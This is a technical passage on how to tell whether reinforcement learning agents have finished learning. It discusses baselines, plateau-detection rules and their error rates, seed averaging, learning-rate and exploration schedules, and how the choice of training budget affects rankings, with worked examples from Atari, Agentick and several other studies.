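In Freeway, an agent can do well by moving steadily forward, so a score of 19.1 is less impressive than the comparison with the random policy suggests. In Tennis, the best constant policy loses no points because it effectively doesn't play. The learning agents got almost the same score, and an agent that has learned only to avoid losing points could show a long, stable plateau there. With the reference scores in Schaul and colleagues' table, −21.4 for random and −6.7 for the human, a score of 0 normalizes to 1.46, so an agent can rate well above human level without playing.

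Bellemare and colleagues also used the baselines to normalise scores, setting the worst baseline to 0 and the best to 1. In Freeway, the best learning agent got 0.85, so a simpler policy did better. But this scale can also be uninformative when the baselines score very little. In Zaxxon, the best baseline scored only 2 points and the best learning agent 3,365, giving the agent a normalised score of over 1,600.

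In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) tested policies that involve no learning but, unlike constant actions, respond to the environment. They drew the weights of small neural networks at random, ran each network on standard control tasks, and examined the distribution of scores. Such a network responds consistently to similar situations, unlike a policy that picks each action at random. Some of the networks performed well, and Oller and colleagues concluded that a few popular benchmark tasks are trivial.

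A fair comparison must account for how many random networks someone could try within the agent's training budget. If 1% of random networks solve a task, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will solve it. An agent that needs thousands of episodes to solve such a task has clearly beaten the average random network, but random search might have found an equally good policy sooner.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used random changes to improve a policy gradually. Their policies are linear, meaning each action is a weighted sum of the robot's measurements. The basic version of the algorithm picks a random direction in which to change the weights, runs one episode with a small step in that direction and another with an equal step the opposite way, and compares the returns. It repeats this for several directions,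 then moves the weights towards the changes that did better. Because this is a learning method, it serves as a benchmark for other methods, not as a test of whether an agent has learned anything.

On simulated robot tasks, including Hopper, Mania and colleagues' full method needed about as much experience as the leading methods of the time and at least 15 times less computation than the fastest of them. The results varied widely across seeds. If random search finds a policy that earns more than an agent's plateau, the plateau cannot be optimal, just as the constant action shows that 19.1 is not the best possible score in Freeway. But this doesn't show whether the agent would find a better policy with more training.

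A score reliably above random shows that an agent has learned something, but not whether it has finished learning. In Schaul and colleagues' results across 57 Atari games, one version of their method took 38% of the training time to match the best scores that Double DQN reached in a full run, measured by the median game. Its agents were already far above random on most games at that point, yet they appear to have kept improving, since the final median human-normalised score was 128% for the new method and 111% for Double DQN.

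## Reading convergence from a learning curve

Researchers usually judge whether an agent has finished learning by how much its learning curve is still changing. Judging this by eye is unreliable, since the same curve looks flatter on a wider plot. Some researchers therefore use a fixed rule, either to stop a run or to find afterwards when its plateau began.

### Four rules in use

The simplest rule for judging convergence is to count recent successes. Sefrin, Radons and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments*, trained agents to catch a moving target in a small maze within seven steps. A random policy catches the target 1.7% of the time, because 1,330 of the 78,125 possible action sequences succeed. Training stopped once the agent had succeeded in four of its last five episodes. An agent without quantum computing met this rule after 94 episodes on average,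 only about 10 episodes after its probability of success had reached 20%. In a separate experiment with a fixed budget of 250 episodes, its average success rate was 69% after 100 episodes and 98% at the end. Many agents therefore still had a lot to learn around the time the rule would have stopped them.

This rule measures the level of the score, not whether the score is still changing. An agent permanently stuck at a 50% success rate would meet it after about 15 episodes on average. The rule may be enough to decide whether an agent has broadly learned a task, which is how Sefrin and colleagues use it.

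A second approach is to compare each score with the previous one. Dixit and ElSheikh (2022), in *Robust optimal well control using an adaptive multi-grid reinforcement learning framework*, used PPO to control wells that flush contaminated water out of the ground. If Rᵢ is the average return after the policy's i-th update, the policy counts as converged when

|Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁| / max(Rᵢ₋₁, ε) < δ

for each of the last n updates. The small positive number ε prevents division by zero. Their settings were n = 25 and δ = 0.2. If δ is a fraction, as in the formula, the return may change by up to 20% in every update. Their plot of the rule uses percentages, and a tolerance of 0.2% would be far stricter.

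Even the stricter version can miss a slow rise, because it only compares neighbouring points. Twenty-five increases of 0.19% in a row would pass, although together they raise the return by 4.9%. The formula also depends on where zero falls on the return scale. In the well problem, the return is the fraction of contaminants removed, so it is positive. On Mountain Car, all returns are negative, so the denominator would always be ε and almost any change would look enormous.

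Dixit and ElSheikh used the rule to decide when to move an agent from a coarse, faster simulation to a finer one. The agent performed about as well as with the finest simulation alone, and the method saved 61% of the simulation time in one test and 76% in another. Switching at fixed times saved only 38%. Moving on too early does little harm because the agent continues to learn in the next simulation, but stopping too early in the last simulation would end its training.

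Comparing averages over several episodes reduces the effect of noise. In *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022) trained agents in synthetic environments, which are neural networks that replace a simulator. Scores in a synthetic environment may not indicate how well an agent would do in the real simulator, so the team had no natural target score and stopped training when the average return over the last 10 episodes was within 1% of the average over a window of 20, or after 1,000 episodes at the latest.

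Ferreira and colleagues report that agents learning CartPole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole, trained 30% to 65% faster in synthetic environments than in the real simulator. Agents in the real simulator trained until they reached a target score, while those in the synthetic environments stopped under a different rule, so some of the difference may come from the stopping rules.

The most elaborate procedure comes from Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They trained language models on maths problems and tested their accuracy on separate problems every 5 training steps. After the run, they located the start of the plateau as follows:

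- fit a smooth curve (a polynomial of degree 5) to the accuracies and read off its value at 400 evenly spaced points
- find the points from which the curve changes by no more than 2% of its full range over the next tenth of the run
- keep those points where the best later value is no more than 10% of the range higher
- report the first point at which both conditions begin to hold for at least 6% of the run.

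Suppose that accuracy rises from 40% to 60% in a run of 1,000 steps. The plateau begins at the start of the first stretch of about 60 steps that all meet two conditions: accuracy changes by at most half a percentage point over the next 100 steps, and it is within 2 percentage points of the best accuracy reached later. Neither tolerance can fall below 0.005 (half a percentage point).

The comparison with the later best keeps the procedure from treating a pause as the end of learning, as long as the curve rises again before the run ends. But it requires later scores, so researchers cannot use it to decide when to stop training. Jia and colleagues say they trained each method until its accuracy reached a plateau, but these tolerances apply only to their analysis after training.

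### Stable play and solved play

A rule that identified every plateau correctly would still show only that the score was stable. Board games illustrate the difference between stable and solved play. A game is fully solved if we can calculate the outcome of perfect play from any position. In *A Technique to Create Weaker Abstract Board Game Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Jamieson and Upadhyay (2022) trained Q-learning agents on tic-tac-toe, Nine Men's Morris and Mancala, and studied how quickly they reached this level with different training partners. The partners included a copy of the agent, a random player and a Min-Max player, which searches all possible continuations and assumes that the opponent will choose the best reply.

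Tic-tac-toe ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Suppose an agent always trains against a Min-Max player that picks the same move whenever several are equally good. Once the agent finds replies that lead to a draw, every game without exploratory moves will be the same, and its score will stay flat. It may still lose to a different opponent who reaches positions that rarely came up in training. To confirm that it plays perfectly, we would need to check its choices in every position an opponent could bring about. This is easy for tic-tac-toe, which has 5,478 legal positions, but much harder for Nine Men's Morris, with roughly 10 billion, or Mancala, with roughly 10 trillion.

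Conversely, values can keep changing after play has settled. Jamieson and Upadhyay used a constant step size of 0.4, which doesn't meet the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's theorem. Against a random player, the entries in the agent's table would fluctuate forever, even if the best move in each position no longer changed.

A better training method can also show that an agent plateaued below what it could have achieved. Jia and colleagues call this premature convergence. Their remedy, reward budgeting (unrelated to the training budget), divides a fixed amount of reward among the correct answers to each question. The model gives eight answers to each question. A single correct answer receives the whole reward, while seven correct answers receive a seventh each. Questions that the model already answers well therefore have less influence on training.

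On Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, reward budgeting raised the average score on five benchmarks from 59.9% to 66.5% when used with GRPO, a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. The average also rose with all five other training methods tested, and with all six on a smaller model. Each main result comes from a single training seed, so luck may account for part of any individual gain. But the consistent improvement suggests that the earlier plateaus were caused by the training methods rather than by a limit on what the models could learn from the data.

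But an early plateau is not always a bad sign. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues varied how strongly training pushed Qwen3-8B towards rewarded answers. The strongest setting plateaued first, but the weakest finished with lower accuracy because it learned more slowly.

### How often a plateau rule is wrong

We can calculate how well a rule works if we make assumptions about the noise. Take a version of Ferreira and colleagues' rule that compares the mean returns of two adjacent ten-episode windows, with a tolerance of 1%. Suppose returns are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean. The mean of ten episodes then has a standard deviation of 20%/√10, or 6.3%, and the difference between two such means has a standard deviation of 8.9%.

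If the curve is flat, the means of the two windows differ by no more than 1% about 9% of the time. If the curve rises by 0.5% of the mean per episode, the expected difference is 5%, but noise still brings the means within 1% of each other about 8% of the time. A single check therefore barely helps to tell an agent that has stopped improving from one that is improving quickly.

The calculation uses adjacent windows because Ferreira and colleagues describe their two averages as non-overlapping. If the 20-episode window included the latest ten episodes, the difference between the averages would be halved, and the probabilities would become 18% and 15%. The rule would then be easier to pass but no better at distinguishing the two curves.

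Repeated checks make a run more likely to stop by chance. Over 200 episodes, ten checks on separate stretches would stop a flat run 61% of the time and the rising run 55% of the time. Checking after every episode would raise these rates further.

Longer windows help considerably, but a wider tolerance alone doesn't solve the problem. The table shows how often a single check passes under the same assumptions.

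| Episodes per window | Tolerance | Flat curve | Rising 0.05% per episode | Rising 0.5% per episode |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 10 | 17.5% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 95% | 57% | below 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.75% | 95% | below 1% | below 1% |

Longer windows make the means less noisy and give a steady rise more time to produce a difference. With 100 episodes per window, the rule reliably rejects the fast rise but still accepts the slow one more than half the time, even though the slow rise would add 50% of the current mean over the next 1,000 episodes. Rejecting it reliably takes windows of several hundred episodes, so a rule can exclude only improvements above a certain speed, which depends on the amount of data.

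The noise is much smaller on some tasks. An agent that has mastered CartPole keeps the pole up until the time limit and gets the same return in every episode, so even short windows work well. So before applying a plateau rule, it is worth measuring how much a fixed policy's returns vary and calculating how often the rule would accept a curve that is still rising.

### Flat stretches before a breakthrough

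An agent that hasn't yet found any reward has the flattest possible learning curve. In the task with 16 states in a row, where a random policy succeeds once in 65,536 episodes, an agent that acts at random has an 86% chance of seeing no reward in its first 10,000 episodes. The four rules treat this curve very differently:

- Four successes out of five never occur, so training continues.
- The relative change in return is zero, so Dixit and ElSheikh's rule passes after 25 updates.
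- Ferreira and colleagues' formula divides zero by zero, so the result depends on how the program handles this.
- Jia and colleagues' procedure places the start of the plateau at the beginning of the run.

Suppose the agent discovers the reward 60% of the way through the run and its score jumps. Jia and colleagues' procedure would no longer count the early stretch as a plateau, because the best later value is much higher. With half the budget, the same agent would appear to have converged at the start.

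Comparing the score with the random policy's would catch this case, but a curve can also be flat at an intermediate level. The Hopper robot that stands still has a stable return far above random but hasn't learned to hop. Reducing noise further doesn't help, because even a perfectly measured flat stretch can't show whether the agent has yet to discover a better strategy.

### Averages that hide jumps

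Researchers often average learning curves over several seeds, which reduces noise but can change the shape of the curve. If every agent jumps from 0 to 1 at a different time, the average rises gradually although no agent improved gradually. If 12 of 20 agents have made the jump and the rest are stuck at 0, the average is flat at 0.6, although no agent scores 0.6.

In the experiment by Sefrin and colleagues, for example, the agent changes its policy only after a success, so its success rate stays at 1.7% until it first catches the target. This implies that about 18% of runs have had no success after 100 episodes. The average success rate at that point is 69%, so the other runs must average about 84%. After 250 episodes, only about 1.4% of runs have had no success, and the others average about 99%. More than half of the rise in the average between episodes 100 and 250 therefore comes from runs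 that hadn't started to learn by episode 100. The average curve makes learning look slower and smoother than it usually is in a single run.

Averaging can also make a warning sign look more reliable than it is. Many researchers have linked plateaus in the training of language models to falling entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. Jia and colleagues averaged 12 runs and found that accuracy levels off as entropy falls, but entropy followed quite different paths under different training methods.

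In another experiment, entropy was raised for the first 500 steps, followed by 500 steps of normal training. Final accuracy was no higher than without the intervention. With reward budgeting, entropy was mostly lower than before, while accuracy was higher. Low entropy may mean that a model's behaviour has become more predictable, but it doesn't show that the model has finished improving.

Plotting every run separately is a simple remedy. Researchers can also apply the plateau rule to each run and report how many runs pass and at what scores. This would distinguish 20 agents that have settled at 0.6 from a mixture of successful and stuck agents.

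### Schedules that flatten the curve

Sometimes the training settings flatten the curve. The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights of a neural network, much like the step size in Q-learning. Many researchers lower it steadily so that it reaches zero when the budget runs out. With a budget of T steps and a starting rate of α₀, the learning rate at step t is

α(t) = α₀(1 − t/T)

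When the learning rate decays linearly to zero over the run, the first half of training accounts for 75% of the sum of all learning rates, and the last tenth accounts for only 1%. If each unit of learning rate always improved the score by the same amount, the agent's improvement would be split in the same proportions. Its curve would flatten near the end of the budget, however long the budget was, even though learning had not become any harder.

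If the budget were doubled, the learning rate at step T would still be half its starting value, and the curve would be rising there. To test whether a schedule caused a plateau, researchers can return to a checkpoint from before the rate became very small and continue training at a constant rate. Lowering the rate can also raise the score for a while, because smaller updates may let the policy settle.

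Jia and colleagues used a constant learning rate, so a decaying rate cannot explain the plateaus in their runs.

Exploration schedules affect the training score more directly. Suppose an agent chooses among ten actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. The agent has already learned which action is best, but it picks at random with probability ε, so its average score is 1 − 0.9ε. If ε falls from 1 to 0.05 and stays there, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.955 and levels off, even though the agent has learned nothing new. An evaluation without exploration would give a score of 1 throughout.

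Exploration that falls to zero can also create a genuine plateau, because the agent no longer tries actions that might be better. In Sefrin and colleagues' second maze experiment, agents that settled faster on one route were slower to find another. The researchers moved the target to a different route midway through training, and the agents used a forgetting mechanism that pulls the policy back towards random choice. With the weakest forgetting, agents without quantum computing took an average of 57 episodes to meet the four-out-of-five rule for the first route and 171 for the second. With stronger forgetting, they took 108 and 122.

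### Agentick: two million steps on 37 tasks

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) defends its training budget in unusual detail. Agentick is a benchmark of 37 tasks in small grid worlds, such as finding keys, pushing boxes and avoiding pursuers, each with four levels of difficulty. A separate PPO agent learned each task at each level from images. Each of these 148 agents trained for 2 million steps, or 296 million in total. The settings list a single learning rate, so the learning curves probably did not flatten because the rate decayed.

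During training, each agent regularly played one test episode. The learning curves show the success rate over the latest 31 of these episodes. Berseth recovered the curves for 126 of the 148 agents. The table gives the average success rate at four points and the gain from each doubling of training. The last row weights every task equally.

| Level | Curves | 0.5M steps | 1M | 1.5M | 2M | Gain from 0.5M to 1M | Gain from 1M to 2M |
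|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 37 | 0.441 | 0.573 | 0.656 | 0.679 | 0.132 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 37 | 0.217 | 0.282 | 0.313 | 0.339 | 0.065 | 0.057 |
| Hard | 31 | 0.167 | 0.221 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.018 |
| Expert | 21 | 0.141 | 0.181 | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| All tasks | 126 | 0.243 | 0.329 | 0.377 | 0.393 | 0.086 | 0.064 |

Between these points, the overall success rate rose by 0.086, then 0.048, then 0.016. Berseth also compared each task's success rate, averaged over its levels of difficulty, at 1.5 million and 2 million steps. The rate changed by at most 0.05 on 32 of the 37 tasks and by at most 0.10 on 36, with a median change of 0.016.

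The paper describes the curves as nearly stationary for 36 of the 37 tasks and concludes that this supports the budget as a practical limit but doesn't prove strict convergence. It adds that longer training, other algorithms or a different task order may still change the results. The paper is inconsistent about the length of the stationary stretch, giving it as the last 0.5 million steps in the main results and the last 0.8 million in the discussion of limitations.

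Progress per doubling of training steps gives weaker evidence of convergence. The first doubling raised the success rate by 0.086 and the second by 0.064, about three quarters as much. On the easy and medium levels, the second gain was more than 80% as large as the first. Equal gains per doubling look like a flattening curve when the step axis is linear, because each doubling takes twice as many steps as the one before.

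The two ways of measuring progress lead to different predictions. If each further half million steps brought a third of the previous gain, as happened at the end of the run, the success rate would level off at about 0.40. If each doubling of the training steps brought three quarters of the previous gain, the success rate would reach 0.44 after 4 million steps and continue to rise. Four points are too few to choose between these predictions or to fit an asymptote.

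Progress slowed towards the end, even when measured per doubling of training steps. Going from 1 million to 1.5 million steps is about 0.58 of a doubling, so the gain of 0.048 corresponds to 0.082 per doubling. The last half million steps are about 0.42 of a doubling, so the gain of 0.016 corresponds to 0.039 per doubling. But this last gain is small compared with the noise. If the test episodes are independent, the standard error of the difference is up to 0.011, so the true gain over the last half million steps could plausibly be between zero and almost 0.04.

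The test for individual tasks has similar problems. A task's success rate at each point comes from at most 124 episodes (four agents with 31 episodes each), so the median change of 0.016 is equivalent to two episodes. The tolerance is also the same whatever the task's success rate, so a task on which the agents never succeed always passes, as does one on which success rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The number of tasks that pass therefore doesn't distinguish tasks the agents have mastered from tasks they have hardly begun to learn.

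All 22 missing curves are from the harder levels (6 hard, 16 expert), so including them would probably lower the average success rate. Their effect on the apparent plateau is less clear, since these agents may have stayed near zero throughout or started to improve late.

In the final evaluation, where each agent played 25 episodes, the success rate was also only 0.196, about half of the 0.393 in the learning curves. The missing curves cannot explain this gap, because the average over all 148 agents would still be about 0.33 if the agents without curves had never succeeded. A plateau in the periodic tests may therefore not mean that the final score has also plateaued. PPO agents with a budget of 500,000 steps had a success rate of 0.135 in the same final evaluation, so quadrupling the budget raised it by 45%.

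The choice of budget affects how PPO compares with other systems. Agentick ranks them by normalised score, with a scripted solver as the reference. Three of the entries are:

| System | Normalised score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| PPO, 0.5 million steps | 0.226 | 0.17 to 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.228 | 0.16 to 0.29 |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 0.287 | 0.21 to 0.37 |

PPO scored level with Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with no training on Agentick, at the smaller budget and ahead of it at the larger one. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so that lead is uncertain. Since all systems played the same episodes, comparing their scores task by task might give a clearer answer than comparing separate intervals.

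The choice of reward affected scores even more than the budget did. After 500,000 steps, PPO agents that received a reward only at the end of the episode scored 0.074, compared with 0.226 for those that also received rewards during the episode.

PPO did best on tasks with several agents, where its score of 0.432 was the highest in the main comparison. The runner-up, a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained to imitate the scripted solver, scored 0.348. At 500,000 steps, PPO scored 0.352 on these tasks, which would have put it practically level with the runner-up. Overall, PPO is still slightly behind GPT-5 mini, a language model that was not trained on the benchmark and scored 0.309. PPO's normalised score rose by about 0.03 with each doubling of training steps between 0.5 million and 2 million. One more doubling at that pace would put it ahead of GPT-5 mini, but it would stay behind if its score has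 truly plateaued.

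## Experiments that change the training budget

The most direct way to find out whether an agent has finished learning is to train it for longer. When Berseth quadrupled the budget on Agentick, PPO went from matching a small language model to outperforming it. A comparison at a single budget cannot reveal such changes, and on Atari alone, researchers have used budgets that differ by a factor of 500.

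### Atari budgets since DQN

The experiments that introduced DQN in 2015 set the standard length of 200 million frames. Castro lists several budgets that researchers have used since. In 2020, Kaiser and colleagues introduced the 100k benchmark, which allows only 100,000 steps. Graesser and colleagues (2022) used 40 million frames to study sparse neural networks, Ceron and colleagues (2023) used 100 million to study batch sizes, and Farebrother and colleagues (2023) used 4 million.

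| Frames | Steps | Playing time | Share of the standard budget |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 million | 50 million | 38 days | 100% |
| 100 million | 25 million | 19 days | 50% |
| 40 million | 10 million | 8 days | 20% |
| 4 million | 1 million | 19 hours | 2% |
| 400,000 | 100,000 | under 2 hours | 0.2% |

Castro suspects that computing costs explain most of these choices, and recommends that researchers state the length of their experiments and explain how it relates to their question. Patterson and colleagues advise choosing a length that suits the question. By that standard, a study of both early learning and final performance needs more than one length. Machado and colleagues partly meet this need by reporting scores at several points in each run.

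Castro points out that the right length may also depend on the discount factor. In value iteration, halving the error can take 69 sweeps with γ = 0.99, but 693 with γ = 0.999. If learning from experience slows similarly, a budget that suits an agent with γ = 0.99 could be far too short for one with γ = 0.999.

After a given number of steps, an agent may have finished learning one game and barely started on another, so an average over many games mixes final performance with early progress and depends on which games are included. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, on different subsets of the Atari games and found that the ranking could change with the subset. Castro therefore recommends analysing each game separately.

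### How a ranking reverses

A ranking can reverse because one method learns quickly but levels off early, while another is slower but gets further. Suppose two methods have exponential learning curves, where t is the training length in millions of steps:

A(t) = 1.0 × (1 − e^(−t/2))

B(t) = 0.7 × (1 − e^(−t/0.5))

Method A approaches a limit of 1.0 with a time constant of 2 million steps, and method B approaches a limit of 0.7 with a time constant of 0.5 million steps. The time constant is the number of steps a method takes to cover 63% of the distance to its limit.

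| Budget (million steps) | A | B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The curves cross near 2.4 million steps. With a budget of 1 million steps, a paper would report that B is better by 0.21, and with a budget of 5 million, that A is better by 0.22. Each result would be correct for its budget, and running more seeds would only make it look more certain.

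The learning curves give some warning that the ranking may not last. At 2 million steps, B is still ahead, but its curve looks flat, while A is improving about seven times as fast. This warning is less reliable with real curves, because A could also level off soon after the budget runs out.

Crossing curves also cause problems during tuning. Researchers usually try several values for hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training, such as the learning rate. Patterson and colleagues note that automatic searches sometimes stop runs early. If A and B were two settings of the same method, a search that kept the better one after 1 million steps would discard the one that performs better in the long run.

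According to Castro, a co-author of the study, Ceron and colleagues showed in *On the Consistency of Hyper-parameter Selection in Value-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the ranking of algorithms on Atari can be highly sensitive to the length of the experiment. They also found that hyperparameters strongly affect both scores and rankings, and that the size of this effect varies widely between games.

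### Settings chosen for a different budget

When researchers change the budget but not the hyperparameters, they may test a badly configured agent. In *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*, Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba (2026) trained DQN agents for 50,000 steps. Each agent collected 500 steps of experience before its first update and reduced its exploration over the first 25,000 steps. The 100k benchmark cuts the standard Atari budget to one five-hundredth. The same cut here would leave 100 steps, so the run would end before the first update, however good the learning method was.

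A well-known dispute on the 100k benchmark concerned such settings. Kaiser and colleagues reported that their method, SimPLe, outperformed Rainbow. Castro recounts that van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) then showed that Rainbow was significantly stronger when properly tuned. Both comparisons gave the methods the same number of steps, but the first result depended on how well the settings suited a short run.

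A single setting can matter more than the choice of method. Zhang and colleagues compared PPO with their own method, ANO, on six simulated robot tasks, and the two scored almost the same at a learning rate of 0.0003. When they raised the rate to 0.001 and kept everything else fixed, PPO's normalised score, averaged over the middle half of the results, fell from 0.92 to 0.42, while ANO's hardly changed. A comparison at a new budget should therefore include some tuning at that budget, with similar effort for each method.

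It also helps to test a method outside the budget it was designed for. Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) developed an agent called BBF for the 100k benchmark. Castro reports that they then trained it for longer to check that it could keep improving and that they had not merely fitted it to the short budget. Longer training can reveal a method that trades a higher plateau for early speed, as B does in the example above.

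### When training length is a confound

A confound is a difference between two conditions that could explain a result in place of the cause under study. Training length can be a confound even when both conditions have the same budget, because one agent may be closer to its own limit than the other. For a training length T, we can write

A(T) − B(T) = (limit of A − limit of B) − (gap of A − gap of B)

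where each gap is the distance that the agent still has to go to reach its limit. At 1 million steps, the two exponential curves give

0.300 − (0.607 − 0.095) = −0.212

A has the higher limit, but B scores higher because A's gap exceeds B's by more than the difference in limits. The observed difference equals the difference in limits only if the two gaps are equal.

Equal budgets support a conditional conclusion, such as "B scores higher after 1 million steps." The confound arises when someone uses this result to explain what limits A, such as a network that is too small or an inability to handle harder tasks. The same problem affects comparisons between tasks, reward functions and, in safety benchmarks, amounts of unsafe behaviour.

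The wireless study shows how researchers can investigate such a confound. A base station sends data to several users and chooses a transmission power of 0, 1, 2 or 3 watts for each, which gives 64 combinations with three users and 1,024 with five. The agent's reward is the total data rate minus a penalty for power. Iradukunda and colleagues trained their agents for 50,000 steps in both cases, or about 780 steps per combination with three users and 49 with five.

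They judged from the learning curves that DQN had converged with three users but only partly with five. The table shows the average data rates in the final evaluation. The fixed-power policy always sends 2 watts to each user.

| Method | Training steps | Three users | Five users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random policy | none | 2.22 | 3.71 |
| Fixed power | none | 3.07 | 5.12 |
| DQN | 50,000 | 2.72 | 3.66 |
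| DQN | 200,000 | not tested | 3.94 |
| DQN with two refinements | 50,000 | 3.27 | 4.45 |
| Neural contextual bandit | 50,000 | 4.01 | 6.69 |

DQN achieved 89% of the fixed policy's data rate with three users, but only 71% with five. The drop might mean that DQN copes badly with larger problems, but it might also be due to too little training, because the agents with five users were apparently further from convergence.

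To distinguish between these explanations, Iradukunda and colleagues trained DQN for four times as long in the five-user case. The data rate rose by 0.28, which closed about a fifth of the gap to fixed power. Two standard refinements of DQN closed more than half of the gap without extra training steps. The team concluded that the budget was not the main problem.

The longer runs are weaker evidence than these averages suggest, because there were only three of them and their standard deviation was 0.59. A 95% confidence interval for their mean is about 2.5 to 5.4, which includes the fixed policy's 5.12. The result fits the paper's conclusion but doesn't rule out a large effect of the budget.

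The neural contextual bandit provides a more precise comparison. In this simulation, the quality of each user's connection changes at random from step to step. The agent's actions don't affect later states, so it only needs to predict the immediate reward. The bandit predicts only this reward, while DQN also estimates future rewards. With the same 50,000 steps, the bandit reached 6.69, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 over ten seeds. The budget was therefore long enough for a suitable method, although DQN might still have caught up with much more training.

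The bandit also casts doubt on part of the paper's explanation. Iradukunda and colleagues attribute DQN's remaining gap to its network, which has a separate output for each of the 1,024 combinations, but the bandit's network has these outputs too. The gap seems more likely to come from DQN's attempt to learn from its own estimates of future rewards.

In the five-user runs, DQN's data rate was slightly below that of a random policy, and accounting for the power penalty doesn't give DQN a clear advantage. A random policy would earn a total reward of about 296 per episode. In a separate test of four exploration schedules, DQN's average over the last 30 training episodes was between 278 and 304. "Partial convergence" may therefore overstate what the agents achieved, since they had made no visible progress.

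Although training with three users converged, not every agent had learned the task well. The data rates of individual seeds ranged from 0.62, far below random, to 3.70, but the average learning curve was flat and did not show this variation. Even the best seed did worse than the bandit's average.

A more complete test would train the agents in both conditions for longer and compare their results at each training length. If the difference between three and five users stayed about the same, it would be less likely that the difference arose because one agent was further from convergence. Another option is to give up equal budgets and train each agent until it meets the same plateau rule, but the result then depends on how well the rule detects convergence.

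### The case for small budgets

A small budget makes sense when the experiment is meant to measure how much an agent can learn from limited experience. A physical robot may take days to collect data that a simulator produces in minutes, and it may wear out while doing so. Someone who can run only 100,000 steps needs to know which method is best at that point, and a method that wins after 50 million may be useless to them. A low final score in such an experiment is a valid result and doesn't mean the experiment was too short.

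Agents can also play well on a small training budget. Castro notes that agents such as BBF have reached superhuman performance on the 100k benchmark. The benchmark can therefore distinguish between agents that have learned a good deal, as well as between those still close to random.

Short runs also leave more computing power for repetition. One standard Atari run uses as many steps as 500 seeds on the 100k benchmark. Averaging 500 seeds makes the standard error about 22 times smaller than that of a single run, so the estimate of performance at the short budget is much more precise. If the researcher wants to know which method has the higher limit, the extra seeds don't remove the error caused by stopping early.

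The saving may be smaller than the number of steps suggests. An agent can store its experience and learn from it repeatedly, so a budget in steps doesn't limit the number of updates to its network. With 20 updates per step, a run of 100,000 steps makes 2 million updates. A run of 50 million steps with one update per step has 500 times as many steps but makes only 25 times as many updates.

### More updates from the same experience

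Changing the number of updates per step, called the update-to-data ratio, also changes how much training an agent gets. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, tested ratios of up to 20 on 11 simulated control tasks. Every agent had 500,000 steps of experience, so the number of updates ranged from 500,000 to 10 million. They reported each method's results relative to its own score with one update per step.

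The extra updates helped some methods and harmed others. With 20 updates per step, SimbaV2, a leading method for these tasks, improved by 20%. TD7, an older method, improved by only 2%, and a version of TD7 with an added normalisation step got 12% worse. Minimalist φ, a simpler method, lost 59% of its score on four of the tasks. On the other seven, its relative score rose to 8.07, but Song and colleagues warn that the method's low starting scores can inflate such ratios.

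Song and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, in which the network fits the stored experience too closely. TD7 includes an encoder, a network that turns each observation into a list of features and learns to predict the features of the next state. On one task, in which a simulated humanoid has to stand up, they measured how many independent directions these features covered. With 20 updates per step, the variation in many directions dropped to almost zero, so the encoder was losing its ability to represent finer differences between states.

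Their remedy adds two penalties during training, one for features that hardly vary and one for features that duplicate each other. With one update per step, the penalties raised TD7's relative score from 1.00 to 1.06, with considerable overlap between the confidence intervals, while with 20 updates per step they raised it from 1.02 to 1.24. A researcher who tested only the lower ratio might have concluded that the penalties made little difference.

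These experiments show that more optimisation can lower an agent's score, but they don't show that more experience can. A longer run normally provides both new experience and more updates, and the new experience may reduce overfitting. Scores do fall in some ordinary runs, as in Machado and colleagues' results on Centipede. To identify the cause of such a decline, an experiment would have to vary the numbers of steps and updates separately.

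A report of training length should include both the number of steps and the number of updates. "Trained for 500,000 steps" describes all of Song and colleagues' agents, although some received 20 times as many updates as others.

### Why a checkpoint is not a short run

A single run of 4 million steps can replace separate runs of 1, 2 and 4 million steps if no setting depends on the total budget. With the same seed, the first million steps of the long run would then be identical to a run of 1 million steps.

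Many runs have settings that depend on the budget. Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 6 million steps and lowered the learning rate during the run. If the rate falls linearly to zero over each run, a checkpoint from halfway through has trained for as many steps as an agent from a separate run of 3 million steps, but at higher learning rates.

Let f be the checkpoint's position as a fraction of the long run. The learning rates of all updates so far add up to 2 − f times the total for a separate run with the same number of updates as the checkpoint. This ratio is 1.5 at the halfway point and close to 2 for very early checkpoints. The checkpoint has had larger updates overall, but it has not had the final phase of small updates in which a policy can settle.

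Either agent could therefore be better. The checkpoint will score higher if the separate run's learning rate falls so fast that it stops learning too early, but the separate run will score higher if large updates make the checkpoint's policy unstable. No general correction converts one score into the other.

Exploration schedules cause a similar mismatch. In Iradukunda and colleagues' standard runs, the share of random actions falls from 100% to 5% over the first half of the budget. If a run of 200,000 steps followed the same rule, the agent would still choose 52.5% of its actions at random after 50,000 steps, while an agent with a budget of 50,000 steps would have spent the second half of its run at 5%. Evaluating both agents without exploration removes the direct effect of random actions, but the agents will still have learned from different experience.

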